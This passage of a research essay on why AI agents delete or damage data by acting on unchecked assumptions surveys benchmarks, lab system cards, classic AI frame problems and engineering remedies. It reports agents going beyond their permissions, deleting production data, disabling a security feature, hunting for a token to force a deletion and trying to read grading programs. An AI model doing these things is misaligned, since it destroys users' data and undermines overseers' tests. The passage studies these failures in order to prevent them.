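These rates don't apply to everyday requests, since every task in the collection had already led at least one agent to cause harm. Some tasks may also be faulty: when three people reviewed 25 of them, the majority accepted 84% as realistic requests with a correct test for unintended harm. If the same share held for the whole collection, and every run on a faulty task had been wrongly counted as harmful, about 42% of all runs would still be genuinely harmful. So the problem is real for requests of this kind, and it persists in stronger models.

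It is less clear that more checking would help, because the agent can't find out from either file, or by running a command, whether the user still needs `file2.txt`. It could ask the user, or write a script that works either way, for example by recording what it has already appended. The tests also check only the final files, so they can't show whether an agent failed to consider the user's needs or considered them and guessed wrong.

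### Three destructive commands in 16,511

Agents repairing servers issued far fewer obviously destructive commands. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent program and model full control of test systems with faults such as a crashed database node or a degraded storage array. Each combination had three attempts at each of 12 tasks. Logs survive from 515 of the 648 planned attempts and contain 16,511 commands. A language model reviewed these commands for dangerous actions, and the final list contains 27.

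Of the 27 flagged commands, 22 were attempts to find or read the grading programs, and 2 disabled a security feature across a group of servers. The other 3, or about one command in 5,500, destroyed data. In those cases, agents deleted live data from a copy of a database, or wiped a server to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault.

This figure is useful evidence that agents don't constantly destroy things, but it isn't a reliable rate. The retained logs cover only 3 of 36 attempts for one Gemini model and 1 of 36 for another, and Gao and colleagues warn that an unflagged command may not have been reviewed. The rate per command is also low partly because many commands can't destroy anything.

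The reviewer also looked for commands that appear dangerous, but some harmful commands look safe. In one task, agents had to recover a SQLite database. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, and opening the database before copying this file can make SQLite discard the information needed for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent lost evidence this way in at least one attempt while diagnosing the problem. A check has preconditions too, and the agents should have copied the files before opening the database.

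Agents also stopped checking too soon after a repair. In a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, a rebuilt server had a new cryptographic key, but the central registry still held the old one. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys. Across all tasks, agents passed 91.5% of the tests of whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of the tests of whether the repair would last, for example after a restart.

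The agents passed only 38.9% of the tests of whether they had cleaned up afterwards. All of those tests came from two tasks, and the agents couldn't see the grading criteria. Some may have thought they were finished because nobody had told them to do things like close the incident record.

### What the laboratories report

Companies that build models also test them for destructive behaviour, and their results for newer models are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss, in simulated browsing and office work. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

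That is a large improvement, but the test measures whether a model respects limits, not whether it checks its assumptions. When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines and deleted three others, it had already checked and found that the names didn't match. The agent that deletes `data_tmp` without comparing the folders is acting within its permission to tidy them, but it hasn't checked. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero is therefore encouraging evidence that it respects limits, but it is little evidence of whether it checks its assumptions.

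In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic uses "reckless" to mean ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's concerns about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal workings indicates that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive", according to a commenter who quotes the system card in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion.

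If so, these actions aren't simply failures to check. A model that already represents an action as forbidden won't necessarily stop after reading one more file. The same may be true of some incidents that look like carelessness.

### Reasoning about actions in text

In other tests, the model reads about a situation and a series of actions but doesn't act itself. It has to work out whether each action is possible and what is true at the end. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three collections of these puzzles, which involve stacked blocks, trucks, crates and similar objects, with up to 19 actions in a row.

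The ProRAC method calls the model separately for each action. The model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the complete new situation, which becomes the starting point for the next call. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the situation from 73.7% to 94.7% in puzzles about crates in depots, but lowered it from 80% to 53.3% in puzzles about moving around a grid, perhaps because the model had to copy out a long list of connections every time.

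Wu and Liu relate the remaining errors to the three classical problems, though they don't count how many errors belong to each.

- The model changed facts that the action didn't affect, or failed to change ones that it did (frame problem).
- It overlooked indirect effects. After someone lifted one block off another, for example, it didn't register that the lower block now had nothing on top (ramification problem).
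- It failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were met, or added preconditions that weren't in the description (qualification problem).

The comparison with the qualification problem is doubtful. McCarthy's difficulty was that nobody can list every precondition for using a real boat. In these puzzles, the description lists them all, and the model misapplies them. Asking whether the boat leaks would be sensible on a real river, and a model that adds such a precondition is wrong only because the puzzle's author has declared the list complete.

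*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, June 2025) tests the frame problem as the ability to pick out relevant information. Oka gave models a single prompt about guiding someone to a library. The prompt lists ten things happening in the city, including a broken-down car, a building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and the models had to identify which ones matter for the route. It then adds roadworks, a closed path and a trip to a museum.

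GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. Over five attempts, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Nine small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Phi and TinyLlama, averaged between 0 and 28. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4o graded its own answers. The prompt also contains no map, so a model can't find the best route and can only discuss one sensibly.

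More importantly, the prompt mentions the dangerous building, while a person walking through a city would have to notice it first. Similarly, an agent tidying a folder does not get a list of ten facts that includes the nightly script.

### Why a reasoning score doesn't predict checking

The chance that an agent decides correctly depends on whether it looks:

*P*(correct) = *P*(looks) × *P*(correct | looks) + *P*(doesn't look) × *P*(correct | doesn't look)

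Text puzzles put the facts in front of the model, so they measure something close to *P*(correct | looks), the probability that a model is correct given that it looks. In Nakayashiki's main experiment, that probability was 100% (32/32), so these models would have scored almost perfectly on a reasoning test that supplied the newer record. But the agents looked in only 32 of 150 runs. They were right in 2 of the other 118, so their overall success rate was about 23% (34/150).

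The same is true of `data_tmp`. A current model would surely say no if asked whether it is safe to delete a folder that contains the only corrected version of some measurements. The agent in the example never faced that question because it hadn't found out what the folder contained.

A poor score doesn't explain a deletion either, because a model that loses track of crates after 19 moves can still list a folder again instead of working out its contents from memory. The PocketOS agent needed to look up where one storage volume was in use, which doesn't take a long chain of reasoning. A model that is bad at indirect effects may also be less likely to suspect that a volume serves two environments, but nobody has shown this by comparing the same models on both kinds of task.

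To test whether poor reasoning caused a particular deletion, researchers would have to recreate the moment before it, give the agent the missing fact and see whether it still deletes the data. The ROGUE-AI experiment with warnings came close to this. Where a warning sharply reduced the harm, the agents could evidently use the information once they had it. Poor reasoning might explain the cases where the model kept choosing the harmful step despite the warning, but so might the readiness to break rules that Anthropic describes.

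## Trials of ways to make agents check

In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents decided correctly whenever they opened the relevant record, so an obvious remedy is to make agents check more often. Since no agent can check everything, researchers have tried to help agents choose what to check, and to build tools that check on their behalf or limit the damage.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose an assumption is false with probability *p*, acting on it would then cost *L*, and a check costs *c*. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth making when

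*pL* > *c*

Suppose there is a 2% chance that `data_tmp` contains something that exists nowhere else and would take ten hours to replace. Deleting the folder unchecked loses 2% of ten hours on average, or 12 minutes. Comparing the two folders takes a few seconds, so the agent should compare them first. If a program could rebuild the contents in a minute, the average loss would be about one second, and the agent might as well delete the folder without comparing.

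The same belief may need a check before one action but not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it to send routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the comparison gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that leaving the folder alone and asking the researcher costs 15 minutes. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the 2% to about 16%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. What the agent should do then depends on the size of the possible loss:

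| Possible loss | Average loss after a clean result | Average loss after a warning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 seconds | 9 minutes | Delete without checking |
| 10 hours | 1.4 minutes | 93 minutes | Check |
| 200 hours | 27 minutes | 31 hours | Ask without checking |

In the first row, a check wastes time, although under the simple rule the agent would check because *pL* is 72 seconds. Even after a warning, deleting the folder loses less time on average than asking, so the check can't change the decision. In the last row, even a clean result leaves too much risk to delete the folder. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any imperfect check that is quick enough, the best choice goes from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check, as the possible loss grows.

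AMV-Guard is a gate that applies this reasoning whenever an agent proposes an action with outside effects. In a simulation of phone tools, 67% of the proposed actions would have done harm. Running every available check reduced this to 24%. AMV-Guard reduced it to zero with about 60% of the checking effort, and it blocked no safe actions. It did less well in a second simulation that it hadn't been trained on, where harm fell from 19% to 8% but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 35.5% to 28%.

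To use the rule, an agent also needs an estimate of *p*. AMV-Guard learned its estimates from more than 2,000 practice cases, which an agent new to a company doesn't have. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), small open models proposed actions on records that might have changed since the models last saw them. The models reported at least 90% confidence in most of their proposals, but their confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones no better than chance. This is to be expected, since an old listing doesn't show whether the folder has changed.

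Even models with good estimates may not weigh them well. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a game in which a prize is in one of several boxes, and each look inside a box multiplies the prize by a factor γ below 1. The best strategy is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and to look otherwise. It found that even small models can handle this trade-off, but that models struggle with similar trade-offs in two more realistic problems unless they get help.

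The rule's most serious limitation is that it applies only to assumptions somebody has thought of. The agent that deleted `data_tmp` never estimated the chance that a nightly script needed the folder. In AMV-Guard, a language model and a set of rules propose assumptions for each action, and the gate can't check an assumption that neither proposed. On unfamiliar kinds of tools and tasks, the model and rules together found 92% to 96% of the critical assumptions, and the gate let harmful actions through in 8% to 15% of cases.

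### Checks that an agent can't skip

If developers know that a check is always necessary, they don't have to rely on the model to make it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a rule in the software around the model that rejects any call that would change data until the agent has successfully recorded a verification step. None of the 467 such calls made with the rule came too early, compared with 4.3% without it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (49% compared with 46%). An alternative design that led the agent through fixed phases still let 4.4% of the calls through too early, and task success fell to 20%.

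*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used similar gates for an agent that handles airline bookings. Before the agent changes the database, the gate reads it and checks the change against the airline's rules, such as those on which reservations can be cancelled. It also checks that the agent has read a record before writing to it. The gates prevented some errors that would have left the database wrong without any error message, and did so again on a second set of tasks.

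For coding agents, *StateMirror* (2026) sets out a more general version. Let *P*(*a*) be the facts that action *a* takes for granted, and let ψ(*q*, *s*) be a small test of whether fact *q* is true in state *s*. The failed preconditions are then

*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*q* ∈ *P*(*a*) : ψ(*q*, *s*) is false}

and the action should run only if this set is empty. The facts include which files exist, which folder the agent is working in and which packages are installed. A test of this kind would have caught Gemini CLI's missing folder, provided that "the destination exists" was in *P*(*a*). Someone, or some program, still has to write that list.

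### Looking before trying again

An agent can also be wrong about whether its own last action worked. Suppose it tells a server to send a customer a welcome message. The server sends the message, but its reply to the agent gets lost, so the agent sees a timeout error. If the agent tries again, the customer gets two messages.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper around each tool that works as follows:

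1. It sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits a moment and then reads the environment to see whether the intended result is there.
4. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success and doesn't try again.
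5. If the result is missing, it sends the request again with the same key.
6. If it can't tell, it waits and looks again, up to a fixed limit.

Step 3 is a read-after-write check, and it has to cover the whole result. An invoice may exist but have the wrong amount, so checking only that it exists would miss a half-finished change. Like PLANEX, the wrapper repeats a step only if its effect is missing.

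Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation with two office tasks, three levels of faults and 300 runs of a small Gemini model. At the highest fault level, duplicate actions fell from 72% of runs to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in the other. In the task with the welcome message, the success rate rose from 64% to 100%.

The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The trial therefore shows that checking is better than retrying blindly, but not how much it would improve an agent that can choose for itself. The keys should have prevented the remaining duplicates, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't. Each key may depend partly on the time, in which case a late retry could get a new key.

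A separate run compared three versions of the agent on one task:

| Version | Task success | Duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the result is missing | 72% | 28% |

The version that never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking. A retry can itself go wrong. It can also rest on a false belief, because some systems take a while to show a change and a check made too early misses it. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can't help when the check reads an outdated state.

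### Keeping track of the odds

In *Belief-State Engine*, the agent's beliefs are numbers that a separate program keeps up to date. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the program a list of possible states and let it calculate how likely each one is. The language model sees only these probabilities, not the history, and chooses the next action. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of state *s*′ is

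*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The symbol ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1. *T* is the chance that the environment moves from state *s* to *s*′, so the sum allows for changes since the last observation. *Z* is the chance of getting this observation if *s*′ is the true state.

The main test was a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and correctly identifies the safe door 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. A second reading that agrees raises the probability that the door is safe to 97% and the average to about +6.7, so a second check is well worth a point.

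With the engine, GPT-4o usually listened again before opening a door, and it chose the right one in 38 of 40 games. Given only the latest observation, it opened a door immediately every time and was right in 32. It did the same when it kept a description of its beliefs in words. This suggests the probabilities helped, but the difference is only six games. In another run with the same settings, the agent with the engine won 21 of 25 games (84%), much closer to the other two agents' 80%.

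On a larger task, with 64 possible states of a computer network, the agent that kept its beliefs in words had the highest average score, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the three agents. The paper's abstract lists six comparison methods, ten variations of the engine and a repeat with another model. According to the results section, the budget covered only three of the methods, three of the variations and no repeat.

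The engine could in principle deal with stale beliefs, because *T* lowers its confidence as time passes. If the agent is 99% sure at 2:01 that two folders are identical, and there is a 10% chance that a colleague edits one of them by 2:20, the engine would lower that confidence to about 89%. The trials didn't test this, because the tiger stays where it is until someone opens a door, and the software for the network task treated the hidden state as fixed.

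The engine also needs *T* and *Z* in advance. The rules of the tiger puzzle supply them, but nobody has such tables for a company's servers. If the tables are wrong or leave out a possibility such as the nightly script, the probabilities will be precise but misleading.

### Learning what an action requires

*EvoBelief* starts without such a table and learns rules from experience. Each rule has the form

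*C* ∧ *A* ⇒ *Y*

meaning that if condition *C* holds, doing *A* produces *Y*. When an action has an unexpected result, the system proposes one or more rules that would explain it. It tests them against later events or, in some environments, with experiments of its own. A rule may influence the agent's choices only after it has worked in at least two separate episodes and with at least two different objects. If it later fails, the system restricts it to the cases where it still works, and eventually retires it.

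In one ALFWorld household task, the goal was to cool a mug. An agent without learned rules gave the command to cool it with the fridge while standing across the kitchen. The command had no effect, and the agent never recovered. The agent in *EvoBelief* had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that it must hold an object and stand at the open fridge to cool it. It went to the fridge first and finished the task in ten steps.

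The learned rules raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ALFWorld from 42.5% to 66.4%. When the agent could also look up records of its past experiences, the rules raised the rate less, from 57.5% to 68.7%, because those records contain some of the same information.

In another test, an agent had to find which of three keys opened a door, and after twenty episodes the correct key changed without notice. The door also had requirements that a model wouldn't expect from its training. On new layouts, *EvoBelief* succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the same agent without learned rules. When the old key stopped working, *EvoBelief* dropped its rule about that key, experimented and learned the new one.

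This partly answers the qualification problem, because nobody had to list the preconditions for cooling a mug. But the system usually discovers a missing precondition or a stale rule when an action fails. That is fine with mugs and keys, where a failure wastes a few steps. With `rm -r`, the first failure may be the loss the rule was supposed to prevent, so an agent should not need two supporting cases to learn the rule. The researchers suggest limits on risk or human approval for experiments that are costly or irreversible. An agent could also learn such rules on disposable copies, as long as the copies behave like the original.

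CUPMEM, the memory system from the experiments with outdated personal facts, can mark a fact as stale before a failure occurs, but only if someone mentions the change.

### Why a cleaner history can do harm

Some agent software deletes or rewrites failed steps in an agent's history, partly because models tend to do worse once their history contains their own mistakes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the mistake is still in the environment. They stopped agents mid-task, edited the history or the environment, and had another model continue.

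In the first experiment, the agent was filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers took 319 cases in which it had entered a wrong value, left that value in the plan, and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 different versions of the history. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, were right at the end.

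| History | Slots right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten, as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history contains the right answer, so a model that only copied what it saw should have done better with it. The most natural explanation is that the rewritten history also marks the slot as finished, so nothing prompts the model to recheck it. The unedited history shows the value the agent entered, so the model might detect that it is wrong.

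That can't be the whole explanation, because only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost were on the rewritten slot. The rest were on slots not mentioned in the edit, and the researchers don't know why. The note may have helped partly because it appeared as a message from the user, and models may give more weight to user messages than to their own earlier actions.

The second experiment, in the simulated phone and web applications of AppWorld, looked at a single change to a database. The researchers varied whether the change was really there and whether the tool's message reported success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that the models then completed:

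| Message | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better with the true message. After a false success message, they sometimes built on a change that hadn't been made. A false failure message led them to repeat a change that had already been made, which Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper is designed to prevent. In the tasks where the original change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. The false failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so part of the effect may come from its wording.

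The researchers created most of these mismatches, so the percentages don't show how often mismatches occur in practice. But they would also arise if software rewound a conversation without rewinding the database, or if a summary left out a failed step whose effects remained. Pakhomov and colleagues also found some that arose naturally. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs in which the agent declared the plan finished, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation was true, but it meant only that the tool had stored the value.

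It seems safer to keep the record of an error until the error itself is fixed. If the history has to be shorter, one sentence on what is still wrong can replace the failed attempts.

### Building the check into the environment

The remaining remedies change the model's tools rather than the model. The simplest is a dry run, such as `terraform plan`, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Railway's staged changes are another example. Abdelwahab explains that they collect a user's modifications into a list that has no effect until the user deploys it. A dry run can reveal that a command would delete the wrong thing, if someone reads the output carefully. But the environment can change between the preview and the real run, so a dry run doesn't close the check-to-use gap.

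A conditional update does close it, by making the check part of the action. The web has had this for a long time. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe requests that a server carries out only if a stated condition holds, for example that nobody has changed a document since the sender read it. This prevents "lost updates", in which two people edit the same document and the second one to save erases the first one's work. In a database, a conditional update might look like this:

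`UPDATE releases SET live = true WHERE id = 7 AND version = 17`

If a colleague has changed the record, its version number is now 18 and the command does nothing. A command can also check the relevant fact, such as `tests = 'PASSED'`, instead of the version.

Zheng and colleagues compared these methods on sixteen kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They timed another program's changes to arrive in the gap. Some made the agent's action unsafe, while others, such as a new note in the record, were harmless.

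| Method | Unsafe writes | Blocked by harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then write in a separate command | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety condition still holds | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was useless here because every change came just after it, which is a worst case. When the changes came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the software made it less than a millisecond before writing. Relying on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier led to unsafe writes in up to 66% of attempts, with sixteen programs constantly changing the records. So a last-moment check by the software removes nearly all of the risk, and a conditional update removes the rest. If the model itself makes the check, it may need several seconds to decide what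 to do next, and the records can change during that time.

The software should also store the version number. When the models had to supply it, some wrote the wrong one. Phi-4-mini did so in 44% of its proposals. A wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version, so the update went through. Across three models, this led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases.

The information an agent receives after a blocked update also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When the agent received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried the same unsafe action 48% of the time. When the message gave the failed condition and its current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

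If an action takes several steps, developers can group its reads and writes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or cancels. In the same experiment, transactions that did both the check and the write prevented all the unsafe writes. Some transactions lock the records they use and make other programs wait, which is impractical while an agent thinks for a minute or waits for a user's approval. The agent should decide first and then let the software repeat the check inside a short transaction.

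A database transaction can't include emails or payments. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that delay such actions. An agent can write an email halfway through a task, but the system sends it only once the related steps are complete and have passed its checks. If a step fails, *Atomix* discards the unsent email and reverses what it can of the changes that have already taken effect. Both systems control only actions that pass through them, so they can't stop a colleague from editing a file directly.

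### Deleting later

Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse a mistaken deletion, but it does not make the belief behind the deletion more accurate. Abdelwahab describes Railway's system for storage volumes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume, Railway schedules it for destruction 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to deletions made through its API, Tom's Hardware reported.

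| Remedy | Closes the check-to-use gap? | Makes a mistake reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | No | No |
| Conditional update | Yes, for the condition it tests | No |
| Transaction | Yes, for the data it covers | Only until it is complete |
| Holding back emails and payments | Only if the system checks again before release | Only until release |
| Delayed deletion | No | Yes, until the delay is over |

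Unlike the others, delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to know in advance what might go wrong. Suppose the agent moves `data_tmp` to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting it. That night the script can't find its input and fails. The researcher sees the error in the morning and moves the folder back. This works because the move puts the folder out of reach immediately, so anything that depends on it can fail while the data still exists.

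The delay has a drawback, though. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complains that a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards the account's storage limit, so the customer couldn't create a replacement.

It can also mislead someone who checks whether a deletion worked. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described moving a database to another region and being left with an old volume that no longer appeared on Railway's dashboard. The command to delete it reported success, but the volume was still in the list. meirelon then tried the API, using the same `volumeDelete` request that had wiped PocketOS's data. It also reported success, and the volume was still there. Attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that didn't help either. After five attempts, each followed by two separate checks, meirelon reported a bug.

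Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. The customer, meirelon, accepted this and wrote that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have made this clear on the first attempt. Another customer, alfer-svg, reported the same experience in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*.

meirelon was a careful user, and made the read-after-write check that Gupta thought Gemini CLI should have made. But the check relied on the assumption that a deleted volume disappears from the list, which is false when a deletion is delayed. An agent with Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper could make the same mistake if its check for success was that the volume had gone. The repeated deletions did no harm here. An agent that concludes that ordinary deletion doesn't work might look for a more powerful method, though, much as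 the PocketOS agent went looking for a token.

### What a check takes for granted

Checks fail in the same ways as other actions, because they too depend on conditions that may not hold. Comparing `data` with `data_tmp` is informative only if both names refer to the folders the agent has in mind, the command compares the files' contents and not just their names, and the agent would see any error message.

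Even the best method in Zheng and colleagues' table protected only against the dangers its condition covered. The researchers also tried five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, and the unsafe action went through every time. In one, an agent deletes a supposedly unused file just after another program has started to use it. The database recorded the new use in a table that the condition didn't check. This closely resembles the problem with the nightly script.

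They then tried to repair that case by adding the other table to the condition. This stopped the deletion when the new use was already on record, but failed in all 100 trials in which the other program was still recording it. The version that worked made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else. It therefore depends on every program that uses the file following the same procedure, which an old, unregistered script won't do.

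An agent could check these conditions too, but each further check would have conditions of its own, so at some point the agent has to act on something it hasn't verified. By the rule at the start of this section, another check is worth making only if the remaining risk outweighs the effort of checking and the result could still change what the agent does.

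## Old problems of AI or ordinary engineering errors?

The agents in the case reports missed conditions that they could have checked in seconds or minutes. When a person makes that kind of mistake, colleagues talk about backups and permissions rather than the logic of action. An agent that can never finish checking is in the same position as McCarthy's program with its rowboat, which suggests that the qualification problem has come back, but these agents failed long before the impossibility of checking everything mattered.

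### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a story about a robot called R1 to explain why this might be a deep problem. R1's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, and the battery comes with it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

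The designers' next robot, R1D1, works out the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers, "I'm busily ignoring some thousands of implications I have determined to be irrelevant," and the bomb goes off.

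The agent that deleted `data_tmp` behaved like R1. An agent like R1D1 would first confirm that the deletion wouldn't rename files in other projects. An agent like R2D1 would spend hours listing facts it didn't need to confirm.

A program can save time by assuming, as STRIPS did, that an action changes only what its description lists. Dennett objects that actions rarely do just one thing. If the description of carrying a plate to the table lists only the plate's new location, the program will conclude that the turkey on the plate is still in the kitchen. According to Dennett, an agent needs a way to ignore most of what it knows and pick out what is relevant without going through all of it.

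An agent with better probability estimates would still have to work out which ones matter. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find that last number among all the others before the bomb explodes. The rule that a check is worth making when *pL* > *c* has the same limitation, because an agent can apply it only to an assumption it has already picked out.

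### The case that the old problems are back

Wu and Liu come close to arguing this when they conclude from their puzzles that all three classical problems remain difficult for language models. Chattopadhayay and Halder make a narrower claim relevant to persistence. They argue that agents lack a "sufficient statistic of history", a summary of everything in the past that matters for the next decision, and that no amount of reasoning over a raw log can replace it. Their own trials don't support so strong a claim, since an agent that kept its beliefs in words did at least as well as their engine on the larger task.

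Neither paper is about deleted databases, so this paragraph goes beyond what they argue. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session, each call relies on ten conditions, and checking a condition takes three seconds. Checking everything would take 100 minutes, and by the end many of the early results would be out of date. The agent therefore has to assume that most conditions hold and most facts haven't changed, and choose which to check. Developers can force it to make certain checks, but only the ones they have thought of.

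Checking only before destructive actions would take two and a half minutes if five of the 200 calls can destroy something. But someone has to identify those calls, and that list is also incomplete. `prisma migrate diff` looks like a harmless comparison. Opening a SQLite database looks like reading, but in the server-repair experiment it could discard the information needed for a recovery. At DataTalks.Club, the routine step of unpacking an archive put production at risk.

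This is probably the best argument that old problems of AI are recurring, because it applies even to a team that already takes precautions. It doesn't show that such cases make up most of the losses.

### The case for ordinary error

Many engineers would consider R2D1 irrelevant to these failures. Nothing in the case reports suggests that an agent lost data because it was considering irrelevant facts. The agents overlooked a few facts that any sensible checklist would include, such as what a command will delete and whether the target is in production. Even without those checks, restricted permissions or a backup stored elsewhere would have prevented most of the damage.

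Jarmak (2026) makes this argument more generally in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The book draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners and other material, and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. In one database incident it discusses, the same failure could affect both the live data and the backups, and a warning in the agent's prompt did nothing to limit this. Jarmak also acknowledges that the strength of the evidence varies by topic, so "many" shouldn't be read as "most".

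The blog Rentier Digital applies the same reasoning to PocketOS. It argues that a company should treat an agent like a senior developer, and that no senior developer on a normal team could delete production with a token from a random file. It says the token "should not have existed, regardless of who used it". Tom's Hardware reports that Crane, whose company lost the data, also blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent.

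*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) uses an older formula from software engineering to describe what a developer has to establish:

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

*S* is what the machine does, *K* is knowledge about the world around it, and *R* is the result people want. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *S* and *K*. For example, an elevator's controller can send the right signal, but the required result, that the elevator arrives safely at the right floor, follows only if *K* includes facts about motors and cables. Since a language model can't guarantee the effects of its actions, the paper recommends giving it the knowledge from outside and verifying the resulting changes in the world.

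For PocketOS, *S* was a valid deletion request and *R* was a repaired staging environment with production untouched. *K* didn't include which environments used the volume. An engineer can supply that fact or have a program look it up. But, as a defender of the recurrence view would object, the formula doesn't help anyone decide when *K* is complete.

### How a GitLab engineer wiped the wrong server

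People were deleting the wrong databases long before language-model agents existed. In January 2017, GitLab.com, a site where programmers store and discuss code, had two database servers. The primary, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, handled all the work. The secondary, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, kept a copy in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer tried to empty the secondary but emptied the primary instead.

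That evening, heavy traffic had left the secondary too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to empty its data folder and copy everything from the primary again. One of them emptied the folder, but the copying program then hung without any useful message. This was normal, because the program waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague who knew this wasn't there, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation explained it clearly.

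At about half past eleven, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files in the secondary's folder and decided to empty it again. The engineer ran the deletion command on the primary by mistake, noticed after a second or two and stopped it. Only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained, according to the first notice from GitLab (2017).

The engineer was therefore wrong about which server the command would affect, and probably also about why the copying had stalled. Printing the server's name would have corrected the first mistake. The second was harder to correct because it depended on how an unfamiliar program behaves, and the person who knew was away.

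Then the team found out that it had been wrong about its backups:

- The storage for the daily backups was empty. The backup program was meant for an older version of the database and stopped with an error each time.
- The system sent emails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right signature.
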